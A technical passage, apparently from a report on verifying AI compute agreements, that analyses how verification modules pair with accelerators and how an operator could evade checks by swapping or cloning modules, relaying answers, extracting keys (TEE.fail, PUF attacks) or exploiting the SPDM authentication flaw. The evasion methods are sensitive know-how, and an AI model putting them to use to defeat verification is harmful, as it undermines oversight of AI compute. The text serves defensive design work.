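The sample licence in Petrie's firmware paper allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, the licence lasts 6.8 days, long enough for a module swapped by hand to serve about 1,960 chips.

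The benefit comes from combining the allowance with a rate limit. If the modules together can issue 100,000 licences a day, the operator's gated accelerators can do at most 100,000 × *W* operations per day on those licences, however many accelerators there are. Swapping modules spreads the permitted work over more chips without increasing it, so the combination suits an agreement that limits total computation.

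The fleet can still have spare licences if *W* is set above normal use. Suppose each licence covers a full day at top speed, but the accelerators average 80% of that. Each accelerator then needs a new licence only every 30 hours. If its module can issue one every 24 hours, the fleet has 20,000 spare licences a day, as many as under the loose cap. The verifier can reduce *W* to match normal use, but this risks stopping accelerators on busy days.

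Petrie's firmware design counts clock cycles, which are closer to a measure of running time. Rules about clock cycles are simple to write, every AI chip can count them, and a chip with several clocks can compare the clocks to detect tampering. O'Gara and colleagues also mention memory transfers as a possible unit.

The operator may attack the meter, whatever unit it uses, for instance by interfering with its signal wires. Petrie suggests taking several readings and checking that they agree. A mismatch must carry a penalty, such as losing the rest of the current licence, or the operator can keep trying. The designer must also decide what happens when the licence runs out. O'Gara and colleagues allow for a chip that continues at reduced capacity, but then an operator could run any number of hidden accelerators slowly with no licence.

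### Simultaneous challenges

Swapping works because the module is free again after each exchange. One party can pose as many participants in a computer network in the same way, which is called a Sybil attack after Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*. Nethermind's summary of that paper, also titled *The Sybil Attack*, explains that if the checker doesn't validate all identities at the same time, a single party can present any number of them by reusing the same resources for each in turn.

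The remedy is to challenge everyone at once:

1. At a time the operator can't predict, the verifier publishes a fresh nonce.
2. Each module passes the nonce to its accelerator, collects a response, and signs both.
3. The verifier's own equipment records which registered accelerators have answered within a short window, *w*.

The accelerator needs an identity key for its response to mean much. Without one, the operator could connect the module to any similar chip.

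A module can serve roughly *w*/*t* accelerators within a response window *w*, where *t* is the time each move takes, or just one if the window is too short for a move. With a one-minute window and five-minute swaps, each module can answer only for its current accelerator. An electronic switch could still connect a module to about 60 accelerators in that minute. Preventing this would require a window of about a second, but with 100,000 answers crossing ordinary networks, some legitimate ones would arrive late.

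Randomly timed challenges make manual swapping risky even if each module is away only briefly. Suppose 20,000 modules each spend ten minutes a day away from their own accelerators. At any given moment about 139 of them are missing, and a single surprise challenge would expose most of them. If the 54 daily interruptions each take an accelerator out of service for an hour, only two or three accelerators would fail to respond for that reason at any given moment.

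None of this affects an unregistered accelerator such as B, because the verifier expects answers only from accelerators on its register. The operator can leave every module in place, answer the challenge correctly, and connect M to B a minute later. Douceur concludes that without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible under realistic conditions. The verifier's register is that authority here, but it covers only the accelerators the verifier knows about.

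If B is gated, the designer can close this gap by tying licences to the challenge. Each module signs one licence per published nonce, and the licence lasts until the next nonce is due. M can then license A or B but not both, so the number of gated accelerators running can't exceed the number of modules, whether or not they are registered. The module doesn't need a clock, because the verifier controls the timing by publishing nonces.

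These licensing rounds should follow a fixed schedule, unlike the surprise checks. If the gap between rounds varied from 12 to 36 hours, licences would have to last 36 hours to avoid expiring before the next round. With an average gap of 24 hours, each module could then keep 1.5 accelerators running. Knowing the schedule doesn't help the operator, because it doesn't let a module produce a second signature. But under a fixed schedule, an accelerator that misses a round, or restarts between rounds, stays off until the next one unless the verifier makes an exception.

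An ungated accelerator doesn't need a licence, so no limit on modules will stop it. The verifier has to find it by physically counting the operator's hardware.

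## Pairing each module with one accelerator by a shared key

A per-pair key is a secret that one module and one accelerator share with no other device. Once module M and accelerator A share a key, the operator gains nothing by moving M to an undeclared accelerator B, because B can't prove to M that it is A. Each module can then serve only one accelerator, no matter how long the licences last or how quickly the operator can switch cables. Any spare licences from a loose rate limit are also useless on other accelerators, since only A will accept a licence from M.

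Pair keys stop module swapping but not a relay between the true partners. Even if M and A are in different buildings, both still hold the right key, so every check succeeds. Pair keys also need a secret inside the accelerator, which rules out keyless chips. An operator who extracts the secret from either device can imitate that device.

### Five steps

1. Identify both devices. The verifier records which module and which accelerator it is pairing, and checks that each is the physical device it seems to be.
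2. Install a secret, *S*, in both devices, or have them agree on one.
3. Authenticate in both directions. M proves to A that it knows *S*, and A proves the same to M.
4. Derive fresh session keys from *S*, and use them to protect everything the two devices then send each other.
5. Refuse any other partner. Each device has room for one partner's key, and replaces it only on a signed order from the verifier.

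The first two steps happen once, at enrolment. The third and fourth happen at the start of every session. In a simplified version, M picks a nonce *m*, A picks a nonce *a*, and they exchange them. Then:

A's proof = HMAC(*S*, "A" + *m* + *a*)

M's proof = HMAC(*S*, "M" + *m* + *a*)

session key = KDF(*S*, *m* + *a*)

HMAC is a standard function for computing a short tag from a message and a secret key, which only someone with the key can do correctly. KDF, a key derivation function, turns one secret into new keys that don't reveal the original. The letters in quotation marks stop an operator from sending A's own proof back to it as if it came from M. Both nonces are needed, because if A contributed none, an operator could record M's half of a session and replay it to A later, perhaps with an old licence in it.

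The fifth step is easy to overlook because in an ordinary server the host computer decides which devices to accept. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026) puts that check in UEFI, the firmware that starts a computer. In a February 2026 message to the Linux kernel mailing list, a developer describes a proposal in which host software makes all the trust decisions. The developer considers re-checking a device's identity after a reset a concern, but not a primary one. The operator controls both UEFI and Linux on its own servers, so M and A have to reject devices they aren't paired with themselves, and authenticate again after every reset, when someone could have swapped a device.

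### Shared secrets, public keys and certificates

The two devices can also authenticate each other without a shared secret. Each can keep its own private key and store the other's public key, or each can present a certificate, in which an authority signs a statement that a public key belongs to a genuine device.

| | Shared secret | Stored public keys | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a device stores to check its partner | The secret itself | The partner's public key | The authority's public key |
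| Who can pass as the partner | Anyone with the secret | Anyone with the partner's private key | Any certified device, unless the check names one |
| What extracting A's secret allows | Imitating A to M, and M to A | Imitating A to M | Imitating A to M |

Certificates conveniently let two devices authenticate without earlier contact, but this is a drawback for pairing. Every genuine accelerator from the same maker may have a valid certificate, so M has to check for A's certificate in particular.

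A shared secret suits simple chips because it needs no public-key arithmetic. But if the session keys come only from *S* and the nonces, anyone who later extracts *S* can decrypt recordings of earlier sessions. The other two methods usually protect past sessions by adding a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which two devices agree on a new secret over an open line. Stored public keys look like the best choice for a module if the accelerator supports them, because no long-term secret has to leave either device.

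### SPDM

An industry standard, the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), already covers most of these steps. It lets server components authenticate each other, report their firmware and set up encrypted sessions. DMTF, the standards organisation that publishes SPDM, includes Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google as well as the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and Lenovo (Cremers, Dax and Naska, 2023, *Formal Analysis of SPDM*). DMTF's reference implementation, *libspdm*, can be built into Nvidia's Linux driver. It supports China's national cryptographic algorithms as well as American ones, which could matter in an agreement between states that distrust each other's cryptography.

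In SPDM, the requester sends the first message and the responder answers. They agree on a protocol version and algorithms, then exchange keys in one of three modes, which match the columns of the table. In certificate mode, the responder always authenticates itself, but the requester does so only if the responder requests it. A designer who wants authentication in both directions has to make the responder request it every time.

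DMTF's *SPDM Specification* sets a minimum of 128 bits for shared secrets and recommends 256. The accelerator can recompute the secret from a unique value in its fuses and a non-secret number that the module sends, so it doesn't have to store the secret.

Some of SPDM's options would undermine pairing. DMTF lets a device have several partners. It also lets a responder that can't generate nonces leave them out, and warns that an attacker can then replay an old session. If a device signs an attestation before a shared-secret session begins, the standard does not prove that the signer and the session partner are the same device. DMTF therefore advises a requester not to open such a session unless some other cryptographic method, which the designer has to supply, ties the two together.

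An optional heartbeat is more useful. Both ends close the session if they receive nothing for two heartbeat periods, and each period can be as short as one second. At that setting, the session ends about two seconds after someone unplugs M, and M can report the gap to the verifier.

### How researchers broke and repaired SPDM 1.2

A formal analysis describes a protocol as a set of rules for which messages may follow others. A program then searches for any sequence of messages that violates a stated goal. Cremers, Dax and Naska used one such program, the Tamarin prover, which assumes that the cryptography is unbreakable. The attacker can read, drop, change or inject any message on the network, much like an operator with an interposer between M and A.

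This attacker can also pass messages on unchanged. That doesn't count as an attack in Tamarin, because messages normally arrive that way. A proof of mutual authentication is therefore no evidence of how far apart the two devices are.

In 2023, Cremers, Dax and Naska split SPDM 1.2.1 into four models, one for attestation and one for each mode of key exchange, because the whole protocol was too complex to analyse at once. Each model met its main security goals. In *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (2024), they modelled all the modes together, using 71 rules compared with 22 to 41 in each earlier model. They expected the combined model to be secure, but Tamarin found an attack that completely broke mutual authentication in the shared-secret mode.

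The attacker starts a session in certificate mode and finishes it in shared-secret mode. Because the responder doesn't keep track of the mode, it accepts the attacker as a holder of the shared secret, even though the attacker has no secret of any kind. The attack requires no stolen keys or false certificates, only access to a responder that supports both modes. The researchers demonstrated it on emulated devices running libspdm by making a small change to the library's requester code.

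The worst case for a verification module is when the accelerator is the responder, because the operator could pose as M and send A forged licences unless A also checks M's signature on every licence. That signature is worth keeping even when the session is encrypted.

DMTF registered the flaw as CVE-2023-31127, with a critical severity score of 9.0 out of 10. According to *CVE-2023-31127 Detail*, the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the flaw affects only responders that support both modes and require mutual authentication, and it is in libspdm, not in the SPDM specification. Cremers and colleagues disagree with NVD about the specification. They found that the standard itself allowed the attack, and DMTF later changed the standard's text. A second implementation, written in Rust, had the same flaw, which is consistent with their finding. NVD is also inconsistent about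 which version of libspdm is safe. The attack worked on 2.3.1, so a reviewer should ask for 2.3.2 or later.

The repair is to check that each session ends in the mode it began in. With that check in the model, Tamarin proved mutual authentication and secrecy of the handshake keys in all three modes. The minimal fix in libspdm only separates shared-secret sessions from the other two kinds, and Cremers and colleagues recommend storing the exact mode instead.

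They also list problems that the repair doesn't address:

- Vendors can define their own SPDM messages, and a badly designed one can break most of the guarantees. A module's licence message could well be one of these.
- Devices with little memory may keep certificates from earlier connections, which can let one device pose as another.
- Version 1.3 allows any number of trusted public keys to be added while the protocol is running. An exclusive pairing has to disable this.

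### The standard today

DMTF published SPDM 1.4.0 in May 2025 and updated versions 1.2 and 1.3 that December. Version 1.4 requires the responder to check that the start and end of a session match. SPDM is now also an international standard, ISO/IEC 25706:2026, although the edition DMTF announced in March 2026 is the older 1.3.1. According to DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features Overview* (2025), the standard is meant to support algorithms designed to resist quantum computers.

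The 2024 proof covers the repaired version 1.2 but not the later additions, one of which has a flaw. In version 1.4, the message that completes a certificate session can carry an extra data field, but the specification's list of what the requester signs includes only that message's header. A November 2026 security advisory, CVE-2026-61810, rates the problem as medium severity. Designers should keep licence terms and pairing data out of that extra field until DMTF corrects the specification.

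The standard is also long, at almost 200 pages for version 1.2.1 and almost 250 for version 1.3.0 (Francis 2026, *Rust SPDM in the Kernel*). Two rival states would find it easier to vet a small subset with a single mode, mandatory mutual authentication and no way to add keys during a session. CVE-2023-31127 did not affect responders that supported only one mode.

### Joint attestation of a processor and its GPUs

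Cloud customers who run a confidential job on a processor and several GPUs need to know that all the parts belong to the same protected system. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a common format for reporting this. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document written by staff of Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia, and is not a formal standard.

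Under the draft, a checking service examines the processor, the virtual machine and each GPU. The customer releases its secrets only if all of them are trustworthy and bound together. An optional field records whether the parts are provably bound to each other, as "true", "false" or "unknown". A treaty verifier that used this format should make the field compulsory and accept only "true". The devices would still need keys or a protected link to create the binding.

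Kostal and colleagues assume that the set of devices stays the same after the initial setup. The result describes only the moment when the service collected the evidence, so the system has to block anyone from plugging in a new GPU while it is running. They also assume GPUs don't share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink, which large training jobs rely on. In a data centre whose operator may be cheating, the verifier can't simply trust the initial setup, and the set of devices changes whenever something breaks.

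### Registering the wrong chip

If the operator controls enrolment and secretly connects M to B while the verifier believes M is connected to A, then M and B receive the shared secret and every later handshake succeeds. The verifier's register lists M as paired with A, and no cryptographic check will correct that record.

Puddu's *Understanding the Capabilities of Privileged Attackers Against Trusted Execution Environments* (2023) examines this kind of weakness in SGX, Intel's technology for running protected programs called enclaves. Like the TPM attestation that Parno studied, SGX attestation doesn't show which computer the answer came from. Intel's version for data centres gives each processor a unique ID, but the computer has to send it to a local server during an enrolment phase that the parties must trust. An operator who controls that phase can register a different machine's ID. Puddu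 concludes that relay attacks would remain possible even if SGX attestation had no anonymity features.

A common shortcut is trust on first use, which means accepting the first device that answers and only that device afterwards. Puddu objects that every usual form of this requires trusting the computer's operating system, if only for a moment. An operator trying to evade verification would know when that moment was coming and could prepare for it.

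Puddu's alternative is a small device that attaches to the computer and checks that the enclave is close by. Attaching the device enrols the computer, and detaching it ends the enrolment. An organisation can move its device to another computer without asking anyone, which Puddu considers an advantage. For a treaty verifier, though, such a move is module swapping, so a module based on the design would need the verifier's approval for each move.

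In a second version, the device supplies a small, single-purpose kernel when the computer starts. The kernel launches an enclave that stores a secret the device also knows, so nobody has to trust the installed operating system. A module could install its key in an accelerator in a similar way, before any of the operator's software runs, if the accelerator had somewhere safe to keep it. But this wouldn't reveal whether the cable led to the wrong accelerator.

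Someone the verifier trusts therefore has to be present for the pairing. This inspector would follow the cable from M to A, read A's identity with the verifier's own equipment, watch the pairing and seal the connection. At five minutes per pair, the example operator's 100,000 pairs would take 8,333 hours, or about 52 eight-hour days for 20 teams. Pairing the devices before installation might be quicker, but inspectors would then have to keep track of them until they were installed.

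### Who can install the keys

DMTF leaves the installation of shared secrets outside its specification. It suggests installing them in a secure factory, and mentions that a trusted third party might also know the secret. Rival states may not have a factory or a third party that they both trust.

The accelerator's maker is the obvious candidate, but its suitability depends on whose side it is on. If an American company's chips are in China and the United States is the verifier, the maker has little reason to help the operator cheat, though the operator may fear spying or sabotage. If China is verifying American data centres, the maker might secretly keep the keys and pass them to the operator. A list of 100,000 256-bit keys takes up only 3.2 megabytes. Puddu found that current attestation protocols depend on the manufacturer's honesty even while the devices are in use, though manufacturers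 often claim otherwise.

With inspectors from both sides present, the devices could instead create the secret themselves through a Diffie-Hellman exchange, so no person would ever know it. However, Diffie-Hellman alone doesn't confirm which device is on the other end, so an interposer could agree on one secret with M and another with A. To rule this out, the inspectors would need to see that M and A are directly connected, or use their own equipment to read a fingerprint of the secret from each device and compare the two.

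Alternatively, each side can load its own random number, and the devices combine the two numbers into the secret. Neither side can work out the secret without the other's number. This suits chips that can't do public-key arithmetic, but each side needs a way to load its number unobserved.

None of this helps if the maker built in a hidden way to read the secret and shares it with the operator. In that case, the verifier should treat the accelerator as if it had no key and rely on physical security.

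### Repairs

When a module or accelerator breaks, its replacement requires a new pairing, which carries the same risks as the original enrolment. If, for illustration, 5% of the example operator's pairs fail each year, the operator has to make 5,000 new pairings a year, or about 14 a day, and each is a chance to register the wrong chip.

When an accelerator fails, its module has to erase the old key before it accepts a new one. If it kept both, it could serve two accelerators, and swapping would be possible again. When a module fails, the accelerator has to erase its key too, in case the old module still works.

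The operator can also invent failures. It reports that A is broken, has M paired with a replacement, and keeps A. If A is gated, it won't run without a module. Otherwise, the operator can use it in secret. If one in five accelerators reported as broken still worked, the operator would gain 1,000 hidden accelerators a year and, early in the third year, would pass the 2,048 that DeepSeek used for V3. The verifier should therefore collect every accelerator reported as broken, or watch it being destroyed.

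Inspectors could attend every re-pairing, but with 14 a day they would have to live near the site. They could instead attend a random 5%, with the operator asking permission each time and learning only then whether an inspector will come. If an inspector always recognises a substitution, this gives about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 60 substitutions, but only a 5% chance of catching an operator who makes just one.

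Spare pairs may be a better solution, because technicians could make repairs at any hour without creating new pairs. Inspectors would visit once a month and prepare a stock of new pairs, which would stay inactive until the verifier activated them. When either half of a pair failed, a technician would replace both halves and put the working half in a sealed store until the next visit. An average month would use 417 spare pairs, and a stock of 480 would cover almost any month if failures are independent. At $35,000 per pair, that stock would cost $16.8 million, about half a percent of the fleet's price.

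## Preventing and detecting copied modules

Pairing fails once the operator can clone module M by copying its secrets. A designer can make the secrets harder to extract and limit what the operator gains from one extraction. But some extractions may still succeed, so the verifier also needs a way to detect and reject clones.

### What a clone needs

To clone module M, the operator must copy whatever the verifier and accelerator A check. If the verifier checks only a signature over a nonce, the private key *k* is enough. If A also expects a per-pair key, the clone needs that key too, and if M numbers its messages, the clone needs the current number. The clone's casing has to match M's only if someone inspects it.

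The clone is more useful to the operator than M itself because it doesn't need to run M's software, which enforces a rate limit, signs only one licence per published nonce, and reports only the readings it receives.

If gated accelerators accept a licence from any genuine module, an operator can use one copied key to license every hidden accelerator it owns. With per-pair keys, the operator would also have to copy secrets from the accelerator paired with the original module into each hidden one. But the operator could still use the cloned module to sign reports that the paired accelerator is idle while it trains a prohibited model.

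### One shared key or one key each

The simplest way to make modules is to give them all the same signing key. The verifier then stores only one public key, and any module can replace any other. But an operator who extracts the key from one module can imitate all 100,000 in the running example.

If every module has its own key, the operator has to repeat the extraction. Let *F* be the cost of the first extraction, including research and failed attempts, and *c* the cost of each later one. Imitating *n* modules costs:

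- with a shared key, *F*
- with unique keys, *F* + (*n* − 1) × *c*

If, for example, *F* is $10 million and *c* is $20,000, unique keys raise the cost of imitating 10,000 modules from $10 million to about $210 million. A state could afford that, and so could the $1 billion project that Petrie's off-switch design has to resist. But if each extraction takes two days, 10,000 extractions would occupy 55 workbenches for a year, which is much harder to hide than a single extraction.

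Unique keys offer little protection if the factory derives them all from one master secret, so each module should generate its own key pair internally and share only the public key. The verifier also has to tie each key to one accelerator, or an attacker could use one extracted key to authenticate any number of chips.

### What TEE.fail showed

The best recent evidence on the cost of extraction comes from server processors. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, disclosed in October 2025) describes an attack on the TEEs of current Intel and AMD chips that uses an interposer between the processor and its memory. The attack requires physical access to the machine and control of its operating system, both of which an evading operator has. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but this setup cost less than $1,000, using second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering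 iron.

These processors encrypt what they write to memory, but the encryption is deterministic, so repeated data can produce repeated ciphertext. The researchers used such patterns to recover an attestation key from an Intel machine with "UpToDate" status, meaning that it had passed Intel's own checks as fully trusted. With that key, they could sign attestation reports for computers with no protection. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server processors, despite a recent feature meant to hide its encrypted data.

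They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran GPU workloads without TEE protection while passing Nvidia's checks. The weak point was the processor, on which trust in the GPU's attestation depends. In the terms used earlier, the answer was genuine but attachment failed.

One of their targets, the blockchain network Secret, had the shared-key weakness. Secret, which has a market value of $57 million, keeps its contracts confidential with a single master key that all its validating computers share. The researchers extracted one computer's private key and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network.

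Intel and AMD both consider such attacks outside what their products are meant to resist. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change the company's position, and lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as the platforms concerned. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no microcode update can fix the memory encryption in existing chips.

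A purpose-built module would not necessarily be vulnerable to the same equipment. The researchers read an exposed connection between a processor and separate memory chips. A module can keep its keys and working memory on one chip, or inside an enclosure that erases the keys when someone breaks in. The processor's designers switched to weaker encryption to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. A module needs much less memory than a server, so its designer doesn't face that trade-off.

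The attack is a reason against building a module around an ordinary server processor or relying on the host's TEE to identify the accelerator. Cost estimates also need caution, since the price of the equipment fell by a factor of more than 170. Later attackers may spend even less on research because the team has published its schematics, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

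### Enclosures that erase the key

Standards such as FIPS 140-3, which the US government uses for cryptographic devices, require tamper detection in certified hardware security modules, as *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) notes. A tamper-responsive enclosure also erases the keys when it detects a break-in.

*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) describes how IBM's 4765 security card protects its keys from physical tampering. A flexible envelope around the circuit board contains conductive tracks, which are no more than 300 micrometres apart on the envelope's most sensitive layer. A circuit inside measures the tracks continuously, on battery power if necessary. If a drill cuts a track, the circuit erases the keys, which the card holds only in memory that needs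 constant power.

Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the highest FIPS 140 rating, all made by IBM or Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although someone broke an older IBM model. The type of enclosure these devices use should suit a module better than an accelerator, which may have to shed 1,200 watts of heat through the casing.

The battery is a nuisance for honest users. The circuit has to run from the day the card leaves the factory, and heat or vibration in transit can cause a false alarm, so manufacturers typically ship these devices by priority delivery in insulated boxes with gel packs. IBM specifies an operating temperature of only 10 to 35 °C for its card. If the battery runs flat, the keys are lost, so the example operator's 480 spare pairs would all need live batteries in storage.

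### Keys from manufacturing variation

A physically unclonable function (PUF) derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences between devices of the same design, so a device doesn't have to store the key while it is off. At enrolment, the device measures these differences and saves correction data. Each time it starts, it measures them again, uses the correction data to remove noise, and derives the same key.

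Researchers have copied physically unclonable functions (PUFs) in two ways, despite the name. The first is to collect examples of a PUF's responses and train a mathematical model on them, which works against PUFs that give different responses to a large number of challenges. *New Family of Stream Ciphers as Physically Clone-Resistant VLSI-Structures* (2019) counts such an attack as successful when the model's responses to almost all challenges are indistinguishable from the original's. *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions* (Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues, 2014) points out that collecting enough examples may be impossible in practice. An operator who has months alone with a module has a better chance than most attackers, so the module should never reveal raw PUF responses.

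Modelling attacks fail against the most common commercial type, the SRAM PUF, which uses the values that ordinary memory cells settle into at power-on. Each cell is nearly independent of its neighbours, so knowing some values doesn't help to predict the rest. Attackers instead read the cells directly. Helfmeier and colleagues used an infrared laser to image the full response of a prototype SRAM PUF on an MSP430 microcontroller. *Physical and Mechatronic Security, Technologies and Future Trends for Vehicular Environment* (2018) describes how researchers recovered the entire memory contents of another small microcontroller, the ATmega328P, from the faint light that the chip emits.

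Helfmeier and colleagues had also made a physical copy by altering a second chip with a focused ion beam, a tool for editing finished circuits, until it gave the same response as their prototype SRAM PUF. All these targets were simple chips, and modern chips with smaller features should be harder to read.

An SRAM PUF doesn't react to tampering. An attacker can remove as much as 99% of a chip's thickness without changing the PUF's response. An attacker can also bypass the PUF and try to read the data after the chip has decrypted it. If the operator obtains *k* this way, the clone can store it in ordinary memory and needs no PUF.

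### Making the casing part of the key

An enclosure PUF measures the casing instead of the chip. Breaking into the casing changes the measurements, so the device can no longer derive its key, even if it had no power during the break-in. Immler and colleagues built such covers from standard flexible circuit board and evaluated 115 of them.

*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) describes a related envelope measuring 18.5 by 9 centimetres. It has two layers of 16 copper electrodes, and the electronics inside measure 128 differences in capacitance between them. Together, these measurements contain at most about 560 bits of unpredictable information. A 300-micrometre drill hole destroys at least two electrodes and removes about 80 of those bits.

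The correction data that removes noise from the measurements may also correct the changes caused by drilling. The measurements also shift with temperature, and Garb and colleagues studied them from −20 to 60 °C. They designed a code to correct noise and temperature effects but not drill damage. In their simulations, an attacker would still face 100 bits of guesswork.

Maringer and Hiller (2025), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, found that this figure was too high. In the case they considered, the hole destroys 23 of the 128 measurements. Each measurement provides 3 bits, so an attacker who reads the rest has 23 × 3 = 69 bits to guess, and other losses reduce the number further. Guessing 69 bits takes about 2 billion times fewer attempts than guessing 100 bits.

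Maringer and Hiller also calculated how many measurements a sound design needs if the correction data must reveal nothing and the key may fail once in a million attempts. Security of 100 bits requires at least 389 measurements. For 128 bits, the minimum is 459 if each measurement is worth 3 bits, and about 1,400 would be enough. They think finer electrodes could make this feasible, but a designer shouldn't rely on the 128-measurement version against a well-equipped operator.

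An enclosure PUF protects a module that is switched off. While the module is running, its key is in memory. Petrie and Aarne warn that deriving the key again might take seconds, which may be too slow to catch an attack in progress, so they would add active sensors that respond in about a millisecond. Immler and colleagues' cover also monitors continuously once it has derived the key. It needs no battery because there is no readable key to protect when the power is off.

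All these designs assume that an attacker makes a hole of a certain size. Immler and colleagues chose 300 micrometres partly because a practical attack would probably need several such holes, or one of 3 to 6 millimetres. They do not claim absolute security, and note that certification bodies score the effort an attack takes because some attack is always possible.

Noise can also force an honest operator to replace working modules. Maringer and Hiller give typical targets of one failed key in a million to one in a billion. If each of the example operator's modules restarts once a day, the fleet derives 36.5 million keys a year. At one in a million, about 37 derivations fail each year. In Garb and colleagues' design, a failure triggers the alarm and erases the secrets, so the operator would have to replace about $180,000 worth of working modules a year. At one in a billion, the operator would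 lose one module about every 27 years.

### A counter example

O'Gara and colleagues propose rising licence numbers, which stop a chip from using the same licence twice. A verifier can use a similar counter to look for clones. M adds one to its count with every answer and includes the count in the signed message. The verifier accepts only the next number in the sequence. As with a rate limit, M must keep its count when it loses power.

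Suppose the operator copies M's key when the count is 500, and the verifier sends one challenge a day.

| What the operator does | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses both devices carelessly | M sends 501 | Clone sends 501 | – | Exposed on day 2 |
| Sets the clone's count ahead | M sends 501 | Clone sends 502 | M sends 502 | Exposed on day 3 |
| Keeps M silent | Clone sends 501 | Clone sends 502 | Clone sends 503 | Hidden |
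| Keeps the clone away from the verifier | M sends 501 | M sends 502 | M sends 503 | Hidden |

Counters are good at catching a thief who copies someone else's device, because the owner keeps using the original and the two devices' counter values soon conflict. An operator who clones its own module, M, owns both devices and can avoid this conflict by leaving M unused.

An inspection could reveal that a copy is in use. If an inspector reads M's count after 30 days and finds 500 while the verifier's record shows 530, another device has been answering challenges. But the operator can defeat this check by passing every challenge to both M and the copy and discarding M's answers, so that M's count also reaches 530.

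To close this gap, M can keep a running digest, a short fingerprint of everything it has signed:

new digest = Hash(old digest + latest report)

The verifier computes a digest in the same way from the reports it received. If the clone sent false reports while M signed true ones, the two digests differ. This check works only if the inspector is holding the real M. If the extraction destroyed M, the operator will present the clone in a forged casing, and the inspector has to recognise the forgery.

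In the last row of the table, the clone signs licences for hidden accelerators and never contacts the verifier, so the verifier has nothing to compare. Per-pair keys prevent this attack. If the accelerators can't hold pair keys, the verifier could countersign every licence with a key that never leaves its own premises. The verifier could then detect a second request in M's name, but accelerators would stop whenever the connection to the verifier failed for longer than a licence lasts.

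### Keys that change after every use

A changing key is harder to keep in step than a counter. After each accepted answer, the module and the verifier replace their shared authentication key:

next key = KDF(current key, *r*)

The value *r* must be a fresh secret that the verifier and the answering device agree on, for instance through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. If the new key depended only on the old one, a clone could calculate every later key.

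If each device chooses a fresh random number *r* for every exchange, only the device whose answer the verifier accepted can update its key to match the verifier's. Once the clone has answered, M's key is out of date. The operator can pass the same challenge to both, but M chooses its own *r* and ends up with a different key. If M answers instead, the operator would have to break into it again to update the clone. Copying therefore transfers an identity from one device to another, and an inspector can expose the transfer by asking M to authenticate.

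The weakness is that an interrupted message can make an honest module look like a clone. This happens if the verifier updates its key but the confirmation never reaches M. If each module answers once a day and one confirmation in a million is lost, the example operator would see about 37 of these false alarms a year. The verifier can avoid most of them by keeping the previous key until M has confirmed the new one. It should accept the old key only for a repeat of the same exchange.

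### One identity in two places

If module M answers at one data centre and ten minutes later at another 1,000 kilometres away, either one device is a clone or somebody is relaying M's answers. The operator can fake network addresses, so the verifier needs inspectors or its own equipment at both sites to confirm where the answers come from. A proximity test would not detect a perfect copy beside an accelerator, because the copy is where the genuine module should be.

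Recording where each module belongs lets inspectors recognize a clone without also checking the original, because the clone is not at its recorded location. If there are 100 clones at declared sites, checking a random 1% of devices has about a 63% chance of finding at least one. Without location records, inspectors would need to check both a clone and its original, and the chance falls to about 1%. Neither method finds a clone at an undeclared site.

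The verifier can also look for modules that temporarily stop responding. Extracting a key takes time, and M probably can't answer challenges while this is happening. Petrie and Aarne suggest having each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal and investigating any that fails to send it on schedule. For modules, the verifier could go further and permanently retire the identity of any module that misses its checks for more than a day. A key that took two days to extract would then be useless. Spare modules need daily checks too, or the operator could work on them for weeks without being noticed.

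A strict rule would also penalize honest operators, because a network failure lasting more than a day could retire all 100,000 modules at once. The verifier would have to allow exceptions for outages, and a determined operator could stage an outage to hide an extraction.

### Revoking a copied key

Once the verifier suspects that M has been cloned, it has to stop accepting M's key. This is easy for reports, because the verifier checks them itself. The verifier also has to decide which of M's earlier reports to discard. Reports from before the last inspection that found M intact are probably sound, but later ones may have come from the clone.

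Licences are harder to revoke, because the accelerators check them. The verifier can publish a list of revoked keys, but the operator controls the network and can keep the list from reaching the accelerators. Making permission expire by default is safer. The verifier could issue each module a certificate valid for a week, and accelerators with a trustworthy clock would reject licences from any module without a current certificate. With 24-hour licences, a revoked module could keep an accelerator running for at most eight days. Shorter certificates reduce this delay but have the same drawback as shorter licences.

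Revoking one module by mistake costs an honest operator fairly little. A new module costs $5,000, and a $30,000 accelerator with a five-year life loses about $16 in value each day it sits idle. If the operator has a spare pair ready, the interruption might last only about an hour, though a large training job may have to wait in the meantime.

If researchers found an attack like TEE.fail that worked on every module of one type, and no update could repair it, the whole design would have to be revoked. The example operator would then need 100,000 new modules, at a cost of $500 million. At the earlier rate of five minutes per pair, 20 teams would take about 52 days to pair them. If accelerators stayed off until they were paired with new modules, they would be idle for 26 days on average, which would add about $43 million in lost value, not counting lost business.

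With that much at stake, the operator would press for delay, and the verifier might hesitate to act on incomplete evidence. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the designs of AI chips so that an attack on one design affects only a fraction of them. Module designs could be varied too. If the operator used three designs in equal numbers, revoking one would stop a third of the accelerators, and the new modules would cost about $167 million. But both sides would have to vet three designs, and an operator who needs only a few clones could attack the weakest.

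## Detecting relayed answers and devices inserted on the link

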